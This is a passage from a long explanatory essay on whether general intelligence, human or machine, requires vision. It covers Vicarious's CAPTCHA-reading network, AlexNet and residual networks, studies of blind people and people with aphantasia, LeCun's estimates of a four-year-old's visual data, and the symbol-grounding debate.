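Dileep George, who had worked with Hawkins at Numenta, co-founded Vicarious in 2010 to build general AI by working on vision. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli explained the reasoning in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020), citing the uniformity of the neocortex as support for the idea that a common set of principles can produce general intelligence. They used the same argument to dismiss the suggestion that researchers should build an artificial wasp first. They thought an insect's brain is a collection of one-off solutions, so understanding it may reveal little about other brains.

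George and colleagues also cared about vision because people use it to imagine scenes. When told that Sally hammered a nail into the floor, most people know at once that the nail was vertical, though no one has told them so. George and colleagues think people work this out by picturing the scene, so the researchers wanted a vision system that could imagine scenes as well as label them.

### How the Recursive Cortical Network read a CAPTCHA

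Vicarious called its system the Recursive Cortical Network and tested it on CAPTCHAs, the strings of distorted letters that websites used to keep programs out. People can read a new style of CAPTCHA without practice, and George and colleagues wanted a machine that could do the same.

The network starts by marking short edges in the image, roughly as V1 does. It represents outlines separately from surfaces, so a letter's colour or texture doesn't affect how it represents the letter's shape. People seem to do something similar, since they can recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one.

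Higher layers combine edges into curves and corners, and those into letters. Each part can shift a little, so the network can recognise wobbly letters. But if every part could shift independently, a letter could break into pieces and still count as a match. Sideways connections prevent this by making neighbouring parts shift together, so the outline stays continuous. George and colleagues took this feature from the visual cortex, where long sideways fibres link cells that respond most strongly to edges with similar slopes.

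The network first processes the image up through its layers to produce a list of candidate letters and their possible locations. Many are wrong. For instance, if a "u" and an "n" stand close together, the strokes in the middle can look like an "m". The network then works backwards from each candidate to find which edges in the image that letter would account for, which also separates overlapping letters.

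Finally, the network searches for the set of letters that best accounts for the whole image. Once one letter has accounted for an edge, that edge no longer counts as evidence for another. The "m" may match the middle strokes well, but it leaves the outer ones unexplained, while "u" and "n" together explain them all. The network finds its answer by passing probability estimates up, down and sideways between its parts. George and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees even an approximately correct answer from this method in a network with so many loops.

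In *Science* in 2017, the Vicarious team reported that the network read 66.6% of the CAPTCHAs in Google's reCAPTCHA style, and between 57% and 65% in three other styles. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA style broken if a program can read 1% of its examples. The network learned letters from clean examples instead of large sets of solved CAPTCHAs. A conventional neural network needed a training set about 50,000 times larger for the same task and performed worse when the letters changed slightly. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, the Vicarious system outperformed competing systems while using about a three-hundredth as much training data.

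These results were impressive, but they did not lead to general AI. Vicarious turned to industrial robots. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it, and George and other researchers moved to DeepMind. George and colleagues had predicted in 2020 that systems like theirs would win in the long term because they learn from less data. Instead, conventional networks kept improving as companies trained them with more data and computing power.

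The likely reason is that people had designed so much of the Vicarious system. Its separation of outlines from surfaces and its sideways connections reduced the amount of training data it needed, because they built in knowledge that other networks had to learn. George and colleagues argued that some of these features would carry over to other signals, since speech and video also consist of smooth stretches with sharp breaks between them. But they describe tests only on images, so their work doesn't show whether a method that succeeded in vision would work for anything else. They also conceded that getting such a system to learn its own structure remained a major challenge.

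### Where the general method came from

The same basic procedure, training a large neural network by gradient descent, now works on images, sound and text, much as the optimists about uniformity expected. This makes it more plausible that evolution could have found a general method too, but it doesn't show that the cortex uses one, let alone this one.

Machine vision played a large part in this history. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The correct answer was missing from its top five guesses for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet showed that networks trained on graphics chips with a lot of data could beat methods that experts had refined for years, and its win led many researchers and companies to switch to neural networks. Sutskever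 later co-founded OpenAI, which built the GPT language models.

Vision research also supplied a part that nearly every language model uses. Very deep networks used to be hard to train, because the training signal has to travel back through every layer and can fade on the way. If each of 100 layers reduces the signal to 0.9 of its strength, what reaches the first layer is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003 of the original. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft published residual networks, which add each layer's input x to whatever the layer computes from it, F(x):

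y = x + F(x)

The plain x gives the signal a path around the layer's computation, so it can reach the early layers without fading. This let the Microsoft team train an image network with 152 layers. The Transformer has the same kind of shortcut around each of its main steps.

Other parts came from outside vision. Speech researchers were already getting large improvements from deep networks before AlexNet won its contest. Attention, which a Transformer uses to relate each word to the others, came from machine translation, as did the Transformer itself in 2017. The shortcut also had a precedent outside vision, because the LSTM, a 1997 network for sequences, gave the training signal a path on which it would not fade. Vision researchers may have found the modern form of the shortcut first, but others could well have found it later.

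AlexNet applied the same small edge and texture detectors at every position in the picture, a design that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's studies of cells in the cat's visual cortex. This was the part of AlexNet most influenced by the visual cortex, and Transformers don't use it. By 2020, researchers were using Transformers, originally developed for language, to recognise images.

Broad ability appeared first in language. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had trained only on text, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples of the task. Image networks of the time mostly chose from a fixed list of labels. CLIP, an image recogniser that OpenAI released in 2021, was much more flexible, largely because it had learned from language, in the captions of the hundreds of millions of pictures it trained on.

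This sequence of events counts strongly against the claim that researchers must solve vision first, at least in its strict form. Nobody had solved vision by 2020, and the work that led to GPT-3 did not depend on a detailed model of the visual cortex. The general method came from people who worked on several problems at once and borrowed whatever worked, not from the programmes that looked for it in the visual cortex.

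The milder claim, that vision was a good place to start, has much better support. Without AlexNet, laboratories would probably have taken longer to invest in large networks, though the results in speech recognition suggest they would have done so eventually. Photographs were a good way to try such networks because the internet had millions of them and anyone could check the answers. Those advantages would have existed even if the visual cortex had nothing in common with the rest of the brain.

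The strict claim could still be true of a method that nobody has found yet. If language models turn out to lack something essential, such as an understanding of how physical objects behave, researchers might discover the missing method by working on video. But the uniformity of the cortex isn't a reason to expect that they would find it there.

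## Human intelligence without sight or mental images

People blind from birth have general intelligence, so acquiring it doesn't require visual experience. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, and in 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, where his lectures included optics. His case alone is nearly enough to prove the point, though someone could object that he had a year of sight. Studies of people who never saw at all answer that objection, and they also show the disadvantages of growing up without sight.

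### Test scores of blind children

Rindermann, Ackermann and te Nijenhuis (2020), in *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?*, tested 249 children aged 6 to 16 in South Africa and Austria. They used two parts of a standard intelligence test, both of which an examiner can give entirely by voice. One measures working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, such as by repeating digits backwards. The other measures verbal comprehension by asking about the meanings of words and about everyday problems. On both scales, the average for children of the same age is 100, and about two thirds of children score between 85 and 115.

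| Average score | Blind (64 children) | Impaired sight (89) | Sighted (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 119 | 108 | 105 |
| Verbal comprehension | 83 | 83 | 95 |
| Mean of the two | 101 | 95 | 100 |

Rindermann and colleagues attribute both differences to experience. A blind child can't glance back at a page and so has to remember what was on it, which exercises working memory. Lack of access to print and pictures also leaves gaps in the child's general knowledge. The memory advantage was 17 points in South Africa but 7 in Austria, where only 19 of the children were blind and their scores varied widely.

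The researchers left out the picture and pattern puzzles that the full test uses to measure non-verbal reasoning, so the equal averages in the bottom row do not show that the groups were equally intelligent overall. The blind children also attended special schools and had no other disabilities. About a quarter of the children with poor or no sight had lost their sight after birth.

Other studies support parts of this pattern. *Deductive Reasoning and Working Memory Skills in Individuals with Blindness* also found that people blind from birth had better working memory than both sighted people and people who went blind later. *Impact of visual impairment severity on working memory and executive function* had no sighted group for comparison, but found no significant difference in working memory between children with milder and more severe impairments. The more severely impaired children did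 have lower verbal comprehension. Visual impairment doesn't always bring this weakness, however. In *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers*, 21 children with impaired sight, eight of them blind from birth, averaged 108 on the same verbal scale, though they had difficulty with numbers.

Blind children often develop language later than sighted children. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* covers 36 toddlers blind from birth and notes that most blind children have smaller vocabularies than sighted children of their age. Blind children also tend to pass tests of false belief late. These tests check whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, sighted children had full marks on these tests by the age of eight. The blind children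 reached full marks too. Delays like these show that sight makes some things easier to learn, but they don't show that it is necessary for learning them.

One would expect blind people to have the most trouble with spatial tasks, and they do have trouble with some. In *Spatial Memory and Blindness*, sighted players beat blind players at a memory game played with sounds in different positions, even though the game gave them nothing to look at. The paper attributes the blind players' difficulty to never having seen. But *Peripersonal space representation develops independently from visual experience*, which compared ten people blind from birth with groups of 25 sighted people, concluded that a sense of the space close to the body develops without sight. Blind people therefore do represent space, though they may do it less well when they have to keep track of many positions at once.

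### What blind people know about how animals look

Animals make a good test of how much someone can know about the visible world without seeing it, because an animal such as an elephant is too big to learn by touch and few people get the chance to touch one. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave the same tasks to 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults, and used another sighted group, online, as a standard of comparison. The participants read the names of animals on cards, in Braille or in print. They ranked the animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

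Kim and colleagues wanted to distinguish two ways that blind people might learn about appearance through language. Blind people might remember what sighted people tell them, such as that flamingos are pink, in which case they should know most about the features that are easiest to put into words. Or they might work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings without being told.

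The researchers measured how easily each feature can be put into words by asking the sighted participants to describe their piles. A feature scored higher when people used few different words and agreed on them. They then calculated how closely the blind group's piles matched the sighted group's, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

| Feature | Ease of description | Match between blind and sighted groups |
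|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The match between blind and sighted people got worse as features became easier to describe, the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. Colour was by far the easiest feature to describe, yet the blind participants' colour piles contained none of the groups that sighted people formed, such as the black-and-white animals. Shape was the hardest to describe and produced the closest match.

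The mistakes fit the second explanation. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. On one question, inference worked better than eyesight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants said skin.

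Blind people may have done badly on colour for other reasons. Sighted listeners already know that polar bears are white, so people may seldom mention it, even though it is easy to describe. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animal colour than about shape. They also could not rule out John Locke's seventeenth-century explanation that a blind person can understand a description of shape because touch has taught them what shapes are, whereas nothing has taught them what white is. Either explanation would account for the table but not the giraffe, so the pattern of mistakes is better evidence for inference than the table is.

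The blind participants knew a lot about groups of animals, but their knowledge of individual animals was patchy. Fifteen of the 20 knew that elephants are bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted participants, but as a group they didn't consistently rank bears as bigger than cows. On the size task, their average agreement with the online group was 50%, against 81% for the sighted participants. These gaps are real but narrow, and the blind participants filled them by reasoning from what they knew about mammals and birds, which is a good example of general intelligence.

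### Language in the visual cortex of blind people

People born blind still have the cortex that handles vision in other people. In *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011) investigated what one part of it, the occipital cortex, does. This region at the back of the head contains V1 and the visual areas next to it. Earlier studies had found activity there when blind people read Braille or thought of verbs, but the sound of speech or the effort of a hard task might have caused it.

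Bedny and colleagues designed two experiments in which the language task was easier than the control task. In the first, ten blind people (nine of them blind from birth) and 22 sighted people had their brains scanned while they answered questions about short stories and, as a control, matched clips of backward speech. Participants got 82% of answers right for the stories and 54% for the backward speech. In the blind participants, the left occipital cortex responded more to the stories, and this difference was larger than in sighted people. If the activity reflected effort, it should have been higher for the backward speech.

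The second experiment, with 11 people blind from birth and 17 sighted people, separated the ingredients of language. Participants heard one of five kinds of recording and then had to say whether a particular word or sound had been in it:

- ordinary sentences
- sentences with nonsense in place of the main words, such as "florp", but with the grammar intact
- lists of real words in no grammatical order
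- lists of nonsense words
- speech played backwards

In blind people, parts of the left occipital cortex were more active when the recording had grammatical structure, and also when it had real words. The language areas of sighted people showed much the same pattern. Activity in a region on the right that responded to sound did not differ between the recordings.

Bedny and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the region contributes to these tasks and is not merely active during them. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the occipital cortex of people born blind, they got worse at reading Braille and thinking of verbs. Damage to the region had similar effects. Bedny and colleagues did not show that the region can do everything the usual language areas do, and those areas also worked normally in the blind participants. Makin and Krakauer would say that the tissue had some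 capacity of this kind all along.

Even if they are right, the result complicates the inference from the size of the visual cortex, because tissue that processes images in most people can be useful for grammar in someone who has never seen. It also means that blind people do not show how well a brain works without a visual cortex, since they have one and use it. Some of it even keeps its usual role with a different input. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* notes that an area specialised for visual motion responds in blind people to motion they hear or feel.

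### People who cannot picture things

Aristotle thought that people could not think without mental images. The 2010 LessWrong commenter made a similar claim about scientific discovery. People with aphantasia provide a test of these claims, since they can see but cannot form mental images at will.

Researchers usually measure the vividness of mental images with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire. People picture things such as a friend's face or a rising sun, and rate each image on a five-point scale from no image at all to as vivid as real sight. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* reports that 0.7% of people have the lowest possible score. *Living and learning with a blind mind’s eye* puts the prevalence of aphantasia at 2% to 5%, presumably by a looser criterion.

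Someone might have ordinary images but describe them modestly, so researchers also use a test that shows each eye a different pattern, such as red stripes to one and green to the other. People see one pattern at a time. Most people who have just imagined the red stripes are more likely to see red first, but in people with aphantasia, imagining them has little or no such effect. *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia* takes this stark difference on an objective measure as a sign that the images really are absent.

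Mental rotation ought to be the hardest task for people who can't form mental images. Participants look at two drawings of an object at different angles and decide whether they show the same object or its mirror image. Most people take longer when the angle is greater, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes MX, a man who suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife's face or familiar places. His intelligence was well above average and his memory was normal. On mental rotation he was as accurate as ten other people of similar age and occupation, but between about 40 and 160 degrees the angle made almost no difference to his speed. He said he compared the angles between parts of the objects, which took longer.

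MX had decades of imagery behind him, so he might have learned what he needed before he lost it. Most people with aphantasia have had it all their lives, and they show a similar pattern. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, they are slower than other people at mental rotation but at least as accurate, and they use strategies that don't rely on mental images. They have more trouble imagining future events, and in questionnaires they report difficulty remembering their own past and recognising faces. So the lack of images mostly affects personal memory and has little effect on reasoning.

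### Does scientific discovery depend on visualization?

Francis Galton began the study of mental images around 1880 by asking 100 educated people to picture their breakfast table. He concluded that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation". That was too sweeping, since *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* recounts that some of the 100 described images as clear as the real scene. But *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* reports a similar pattern in a modern survey, in which people with aphantasia were more likely than others to work in science or mathematics, while people with unusually vivid imagery were more often in "creative" professions.

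The participants in that survey had contacted the researchers themselves after reading about aphantasia, and scientists may be more inclined to do so, so the survey is poor evidence that aphantasia leads people into science. It is much better evidence against the commenter's claim, because a claim about *all* discovery fails if even a few scientists make discoveries without picturing anything. Craig Venter, who led the private effort to sequence the human genome, has said that he has aphantasia.

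A defender of the argument could reply that people with aphantasia use unconscious images. Many of them still see images in dreams, so their brains can evidently produce them. When they solve a spatial problem, their visual areas may be working as usual without the experience of a picture. MX looked at the drawings and compared angles, which is a kind of visual strategy. Nothing in the studies of aphantasia rules out unconscious images. But the commenter's argument was persuasive because many people can remember solving a problem by picturing it. If the picture is unnecessary, that memory is no longer evidence, and the defender has to show in some other way that the unconscious process is visual rather than a more abstract record of where things are.

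Blind scientists make this fallback position even harder to defend. Geerat Vermeij, an evolutionary biologist blind since the age of three, is known for his work on how shellfish evolved defences against predators. He examines shells with his fingers, so although he may well have a detailed mental model of each one, and it may even involve his visual cortex, he didn't form it by sight.

### Seeing, representing space and having a visual cortex

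Vermeij's example also supports the best counterargument, which is that blind people lack only one source of information about the world and live among people who see. A blind child can learn what "behind" means by reaching around a chair leg for a toy, and can hear which way a car is going. Sighted people name the animals, draw the maps and write the textbooks. A community in which nobody had ever seen might have taken far longer to discover astronomy, if it ever did. The evidence shows that an individual can do without sight, but doesn't establish whether a whole civilisation could have.

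The second reply is that people born blind inherit a brain that evolved in animals with eyes. Evolution may have built in some of what other people learn by looking, such as a readiness to treat the world as solid objects that move in three dimensions. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* gives this some support, since it found that brain networks specialised for living things look much the same in people born blind as in sighted people. On this view, a machine would have to learn from images what blind people inherit, because it did not evolve.

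The genes could supply only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each can take four values, so it holds two bits. The total is 750 megabytes, which has to specify the whole body. The genome could hold general assumptions about space and a plan for wiring the cortex, but not a stock of remembered scenes. An engineer could also build such assumptions into a machine, or let it learn them from non-visual data. The argument from ancestry is therefore a reason to think that a machine needs a good starting point, but that starting point need not come from vision.

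The claim that intelligence needs vision conflates three things that these studies help to separate: seeing or having seen, representing space by any means, and having cortex that evolved for sight.

| | Sees | Pictures things at will | Represents space | Has cortex that evolved for sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People blind from birth | no | no visual images | yes | yes, partly used for language |
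| People with lifelong aphantasia | yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two columns each contain a "no" for people of normal intelligence, so neither sight nor voluntary imagery is necessary for general intelligence in humans. This refutes the strict form of "required for learning" and the broad form of "required in use", which holds that reasoning itself would fail without sight. A narrower form of "required in use" could still be true, because a blind accountant still needs software or a colleague to describe a chart.

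No entry in the last two columns is "no", so these studies can't show whether intelligence could do without a visual cortex or spatial knowledge. The cortex is the smaller concern for AI, since part of it evidently serves language when it receives no images, and a machine has no cortex of any kind. Spatial knowledge is harder to dismiss because much ordinary reasoning, from packing a suitcase to following directions, is about where things are and how they fit together. Anyone who moves about and touches things learns where things are, so no group of people reasons well but knows nothing about space. General intelligence may well require some source of spatial knowledge, though people can acquire it without sight.

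## Whether a machine must learn by seeing

A language model might need images even though a blind child doesn't, because the model lacks the child's sense of touch and evolved brain. People who think so point to the amount of data that enters through the eyes, the order in which sight and language evolved, or the way words get their meaning.

### What a four-year-old has taken in

The argument from data is most closely associated with Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He compares the text used to train a language model with the signals a child's eyes have sent to the brain by age four.

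LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, assumed that a model trains on 10¹³ tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, at two bytes per token. He assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 11 hours a day, and that the two optic nerves together have 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second. The child's total is then

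16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

The model's text is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has received about 58 times as much data, which LeCun rounded to 50. On these assumptions, the child has received more data than the model after about 300 waking hours, which is less than a month.

Eighteen months later, LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, repeated the calculation with different numbers.

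| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Training text in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Child's waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual data in bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's data divided by model's | 58 | 1.3 |

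The child still comes out ahead, but only just. Most of the change comes from the tenfold cut in what each fibre carries, and the rest from the larger body of text. The lower rate is the more plausible one. Koch and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second. With a million fibres per eye, that makes 1.25 bytes per second for each fibre. (The later slides also say that a person reading 12 hours a day would need 450,000 years to get through the text. That is the figure for eight hours a day; at 12 hours it would take about 300,000.)

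In 2026 LeCun put both amounts at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. A training set about 30% larger than the one in his 2025 slides would put the language model ahead. Presumably LeCun would not then conclude that language models understand the world, so his argument must depend more on the kind of data than on the amount.

### Why bytes are a poor measure of learning

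When LeCun presented the calculation in a 2024 interview, his host objected that language is already highly compressed (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The sentence "the cup fell off the table and broke" is 36 bytes long. A child who watches it happen for two seconds receives about 4 million bytes, even at the lower rate, but most of them encode details like the light on the table and the pattern on the wallpaper.

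Visual data is also repetitive. The two eyes see almost the same view, each moment looks much like the one before, and a small child sees the same kitchen every day. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 187 million bytes per second, but a streaming service can send a good copy in about 0.6 million, about 300 times less. The same factor doesn't apply to the optic nerve, because the retina has already compressed the signals from more than 100 million receptors into a million fibres, but plenty of repetition must remain.

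LeCun accepts that a child's visual data is redundant but replies that it is also dense with information about how the world works. Redundancy helps a system that learns by prediction, because such a system needs patterns that recur. Television static can't be compressed, and a child would learn nothing from watching it. So redundancy doesn't refute LeCun, but it does mean that we can't use a count of bytes to measure how much there was to learn.

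Zheng and Meister's survey of human behaviour, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, gives a very different count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises their finding that people handle information at around 10 bits per second whether they are typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. The rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. For example, a fast typist might produce ten characters per second. English text is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder than necessary doesn't raise the rate, because the text comes out the same.

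Over the child's 57.6 million waking seconds, 10 bits per second comes to 576 million bits, or 72 million bytes. For a fair comparison, the text should also be measured by its information content. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, 3 × 10¹³ tokens hold 1.5 × 10¹³ bytes, about 200,000 times the child's total. By this measure the language model has had far more data, and the puzzle is how the child learns from so little.

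This doesn't refute LeCun either, because the 10 bits measure what a person does, not what changes in the brain. A toddler who sits still and watches bathwater drain scores close to zero, yet may be learning how water behaves. The two ways of counting give totals for the same child that differ by a factor of 1.6 million, and the amount the child learns could lie anywhere between them.

In *Visual General Intelligence*, Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026) recall an older experiment whose result is hard to explain by the amount of incoming data alone. Held and Hein raised kittens in pairs that received closely matched visual input, but only one kitten in each pair controlled what it saw by its own movements. The kittens that moved themselves were the only ones to develop normal visually guided behaviour, even though LeCun's formula would assign both kittens in a pair the same number of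 bytes.

### What the comparison leaves unexplained

LeCun has a better argument in the small amount of language that children need. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* gives a deliberately high estimate of the words a child could hear by the age of four:

100 words × 60 minutes × 12 hours × 365 days × 4 years ≈ 105 million.

The model in LeCun's 2025 slides trained on 20 trillion words, about 190,000 times as many as a child hears. Something other than heard speech must explain why children need so few. Sight may be part of the explanation, but it can't be the main one, because blind children hear about as much language as sighted ones and still learn to talk, if sometimes later. A better learning method, a brain that evolution has prepared for language, or touch and movement could each explain more of the difference than sight does.

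Many hours of video are not enough to give a machine a young child's intelligence. LeCun's group at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but nobody claims that V-JEPA 2 is as intelligent as a four-year-old.

LeCun's explanation is that researchers have not yet found the right way to learn from video. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes why video is harder to predict than text. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can list all possible next frames of a video. If a camera turns to show a new part of a room, no system could predict the texture of the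 carpet. LeCun proposes turning each scene into a summary that omits such details and predicting the next summary. Someone who knocks over a bottle similarly expects it to fall and splash without predicting each drop.

LeCun chose video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models took off, and he admits he didn't expect the same kind of training to succeed mainly on text. He still thinks training on text won't lead to human-level intelligence. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good for, but they have since become strong at mathematics. LeCun now says that systems which generate many candidate answers and choose the best are no longer pure language models. That is a fair distinction, but researchers have still overcome part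 of the weakness he described without first solving video.

LeCun's position also depends less on vision than the story about the four-year-old suggests. In the 2024 interview he said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated. Brown University (2026) reports that the data he wants for world models, which predict how a scene will change, includes audio and scientific measurements as well as images and video. He expects the first industrial uses to be in factories and engines, where much of the data comes from instruments rather than cameras. So even if he is right that text alone is not enough, it doesn't follow that a machine has to see.

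### Sight evolved long before language

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the argument from evolution in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that the hard part of intelligence is sensing one's surroundings and moving around in them, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple for a creature that can already do that. He wanted researchers to start by building something like an insect, the approach that George and colleagues later dismissed. Brooks has since set targets for AI by age, starting with the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old and the dexterity of a six-year-old.

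Fei-Fei Li gives sight a more central place. She led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs AlexNet learned from, and in 2024 she co-founded World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes. In talks and in her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she dates the first sight to about 540 million years ago and links it to the burst of new animal forms that followed. Sight is about a thousand times older than language. She thinks spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space, supports the rest of human thought. Her examples include Eratosthenes, who worked out the size of the Earth from shadows, and Watson and Crick, who found the structure of DNA partly by building models from metal and wire.

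The present state of AI gives this argument some support. LeCun often points out that language models pass the bar exam, yet no robot can clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher as a ten-year-old can. According to a description of *EP20* (2025), his December 2025 appearance on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he thinks reaching a dog's intelligence is harder than getting from there to a human's. Brooks said something similar in 1990. Roboticists have also long observed that what people find easy is often hard for machines and the other way round, which is known as Moravec's paradox.

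Zhuang Liu, a contributor to *Visual General Intelligence*, adds an explanation of why machine vision looks unimpressive. Nearly everyone sees superbly because human vision evolved over a very long time, whereas skill with language varies from person to person and depends on education. A machine therefore has to see extremely well to impress anyone, while one that writes better than most people looks brilliant.

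Engineers don't have to follow evolution's order, though. Language had to come late in evolution because animals could not learn a language before anyone spoke one. AI researchers could train models directly on the trillions of words that people had already written.

The dates are also a weak guide to difficulty. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times and human language, as far as anyone knows, only once, so by that test language is harder. Nilsson and Pelger (1994) estimated that a patch of light-sensitive skin could evolve into an eye with a lens in fewer than 400,000 generations, which for small animals might mean less than half a million years. Their estimate covers only the eye, and the brain areas that interpret its signals may have taken much longer. But the 540 million years since the first eyes don't measure how long vision took to evolve, because animals were evolving much else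 in that time.

Brooks's argument also didn't depend on vision. He thought a machine had to sense and act, but he was flexible about how. His best-known robot of the period, the six-legged Genghis, found its way with whiskers, tilt sensors and detectors for body heat.

The evolutionary argument has predicted well what would be difficult for machines, since household robots still lag far behind chatbots, but it has done poorly at predicting what has to come first. Brooks expected language to be easy for a machine that could already get around in the world. Instead, researchers produced fluent language in machines that had never moved through it. One can still argue that these machines don't have general intelligence, and Li has said that AGI will not be complete without spatial intelligence. That makes spatial intelligence part of the definition of AGI, but leaves open whether a machine needs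 it to learn anything else.

### Whether words need senses

Philosophers make a more ambitious argument, that words get their meaning from links to things in the world. A program trained on text finds only links between words, so on this view it doesn't know what any of its words mean, however well it uses them. This argument doesn't depend on how fast animals evolved or how much data they took in. It shows that vision is needed only if sight must supply the links to the world.

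The first premise comes from Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each word is defined only by other Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher it, as archaeologists have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would keep looking up words without ever learning what any of them meant.

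Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses and define the rest in terms of those words. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise a zebra on first seeing one. This concedes a lot to the other side, because it means that most words don't need a direct link to the senses. Harnad and colleagues later measured how many do. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), they treated dictionaries as networks of words that define other words, and found that the smallest set from which a reader could work out all the rest was about 1% of the dictionary.

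In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended the second premise, that text contains only links between words. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. In their best-known illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place.

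Small talk goes well, because the octopus has seen many similar exchanges. Then the islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all the islander has. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller tried a similar question on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got nonsense.

Current language models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can answer that people have written a lot about bears, so the models have in effect read other people's solutions, which the octopus had not. This is a good defence of the thought experiment, but it makes it less relevant, because the octopus learns from only two people's messages while a language model learns from a large share of everything published. If success depends on whether the text covers the situation, the obstacle is missing information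 rather than a missing link between words and things.

The premise has also become less true of the systems. Bender and Koller allowed that a program could learn some meaning if its training data included more than form, for instance what happens when someone runs code. Companies now train models in much this way. LeCun explains to Manyika that a program or a mathematical proof can be run and checked, so the system can score its own attempts. Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu describe AI agents that write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The result of running a program is only a small part of reality, but it does not depend on what anyone has written about it.

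In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers argues that there could be a pure thinker, a being that has never sensed anything and still thinks. It could do arithmetic and logic and think that it exists. If such a being is possible, a lack of senses doesn't by itself show that a language model can't think or understand.

The pure thinker may not be possible. We have never met one, and every human mathematician learned to count with fingers, sounds or objects. Even if one could exist, it might think only about numbers and itself, while general AI also needs to think about things like kitchens and contracts. Chalmers's argument is therefore strong against the claim that all thought requires senses, but weaker against the claim that thought about the physical world does. He also accepts that senses may affect what a system can do in practice.

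The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a machine needs sight in particular. An octopus with hands but no eyes could learn what sticks are, and Harnad's basic words could get their meaning from touch or sound. The octopus example is at most evidence that a machine needs some sense, and it gives no reason to prefer a camera to a microphone or a robotic hand.

### What models learn about the visible world from text

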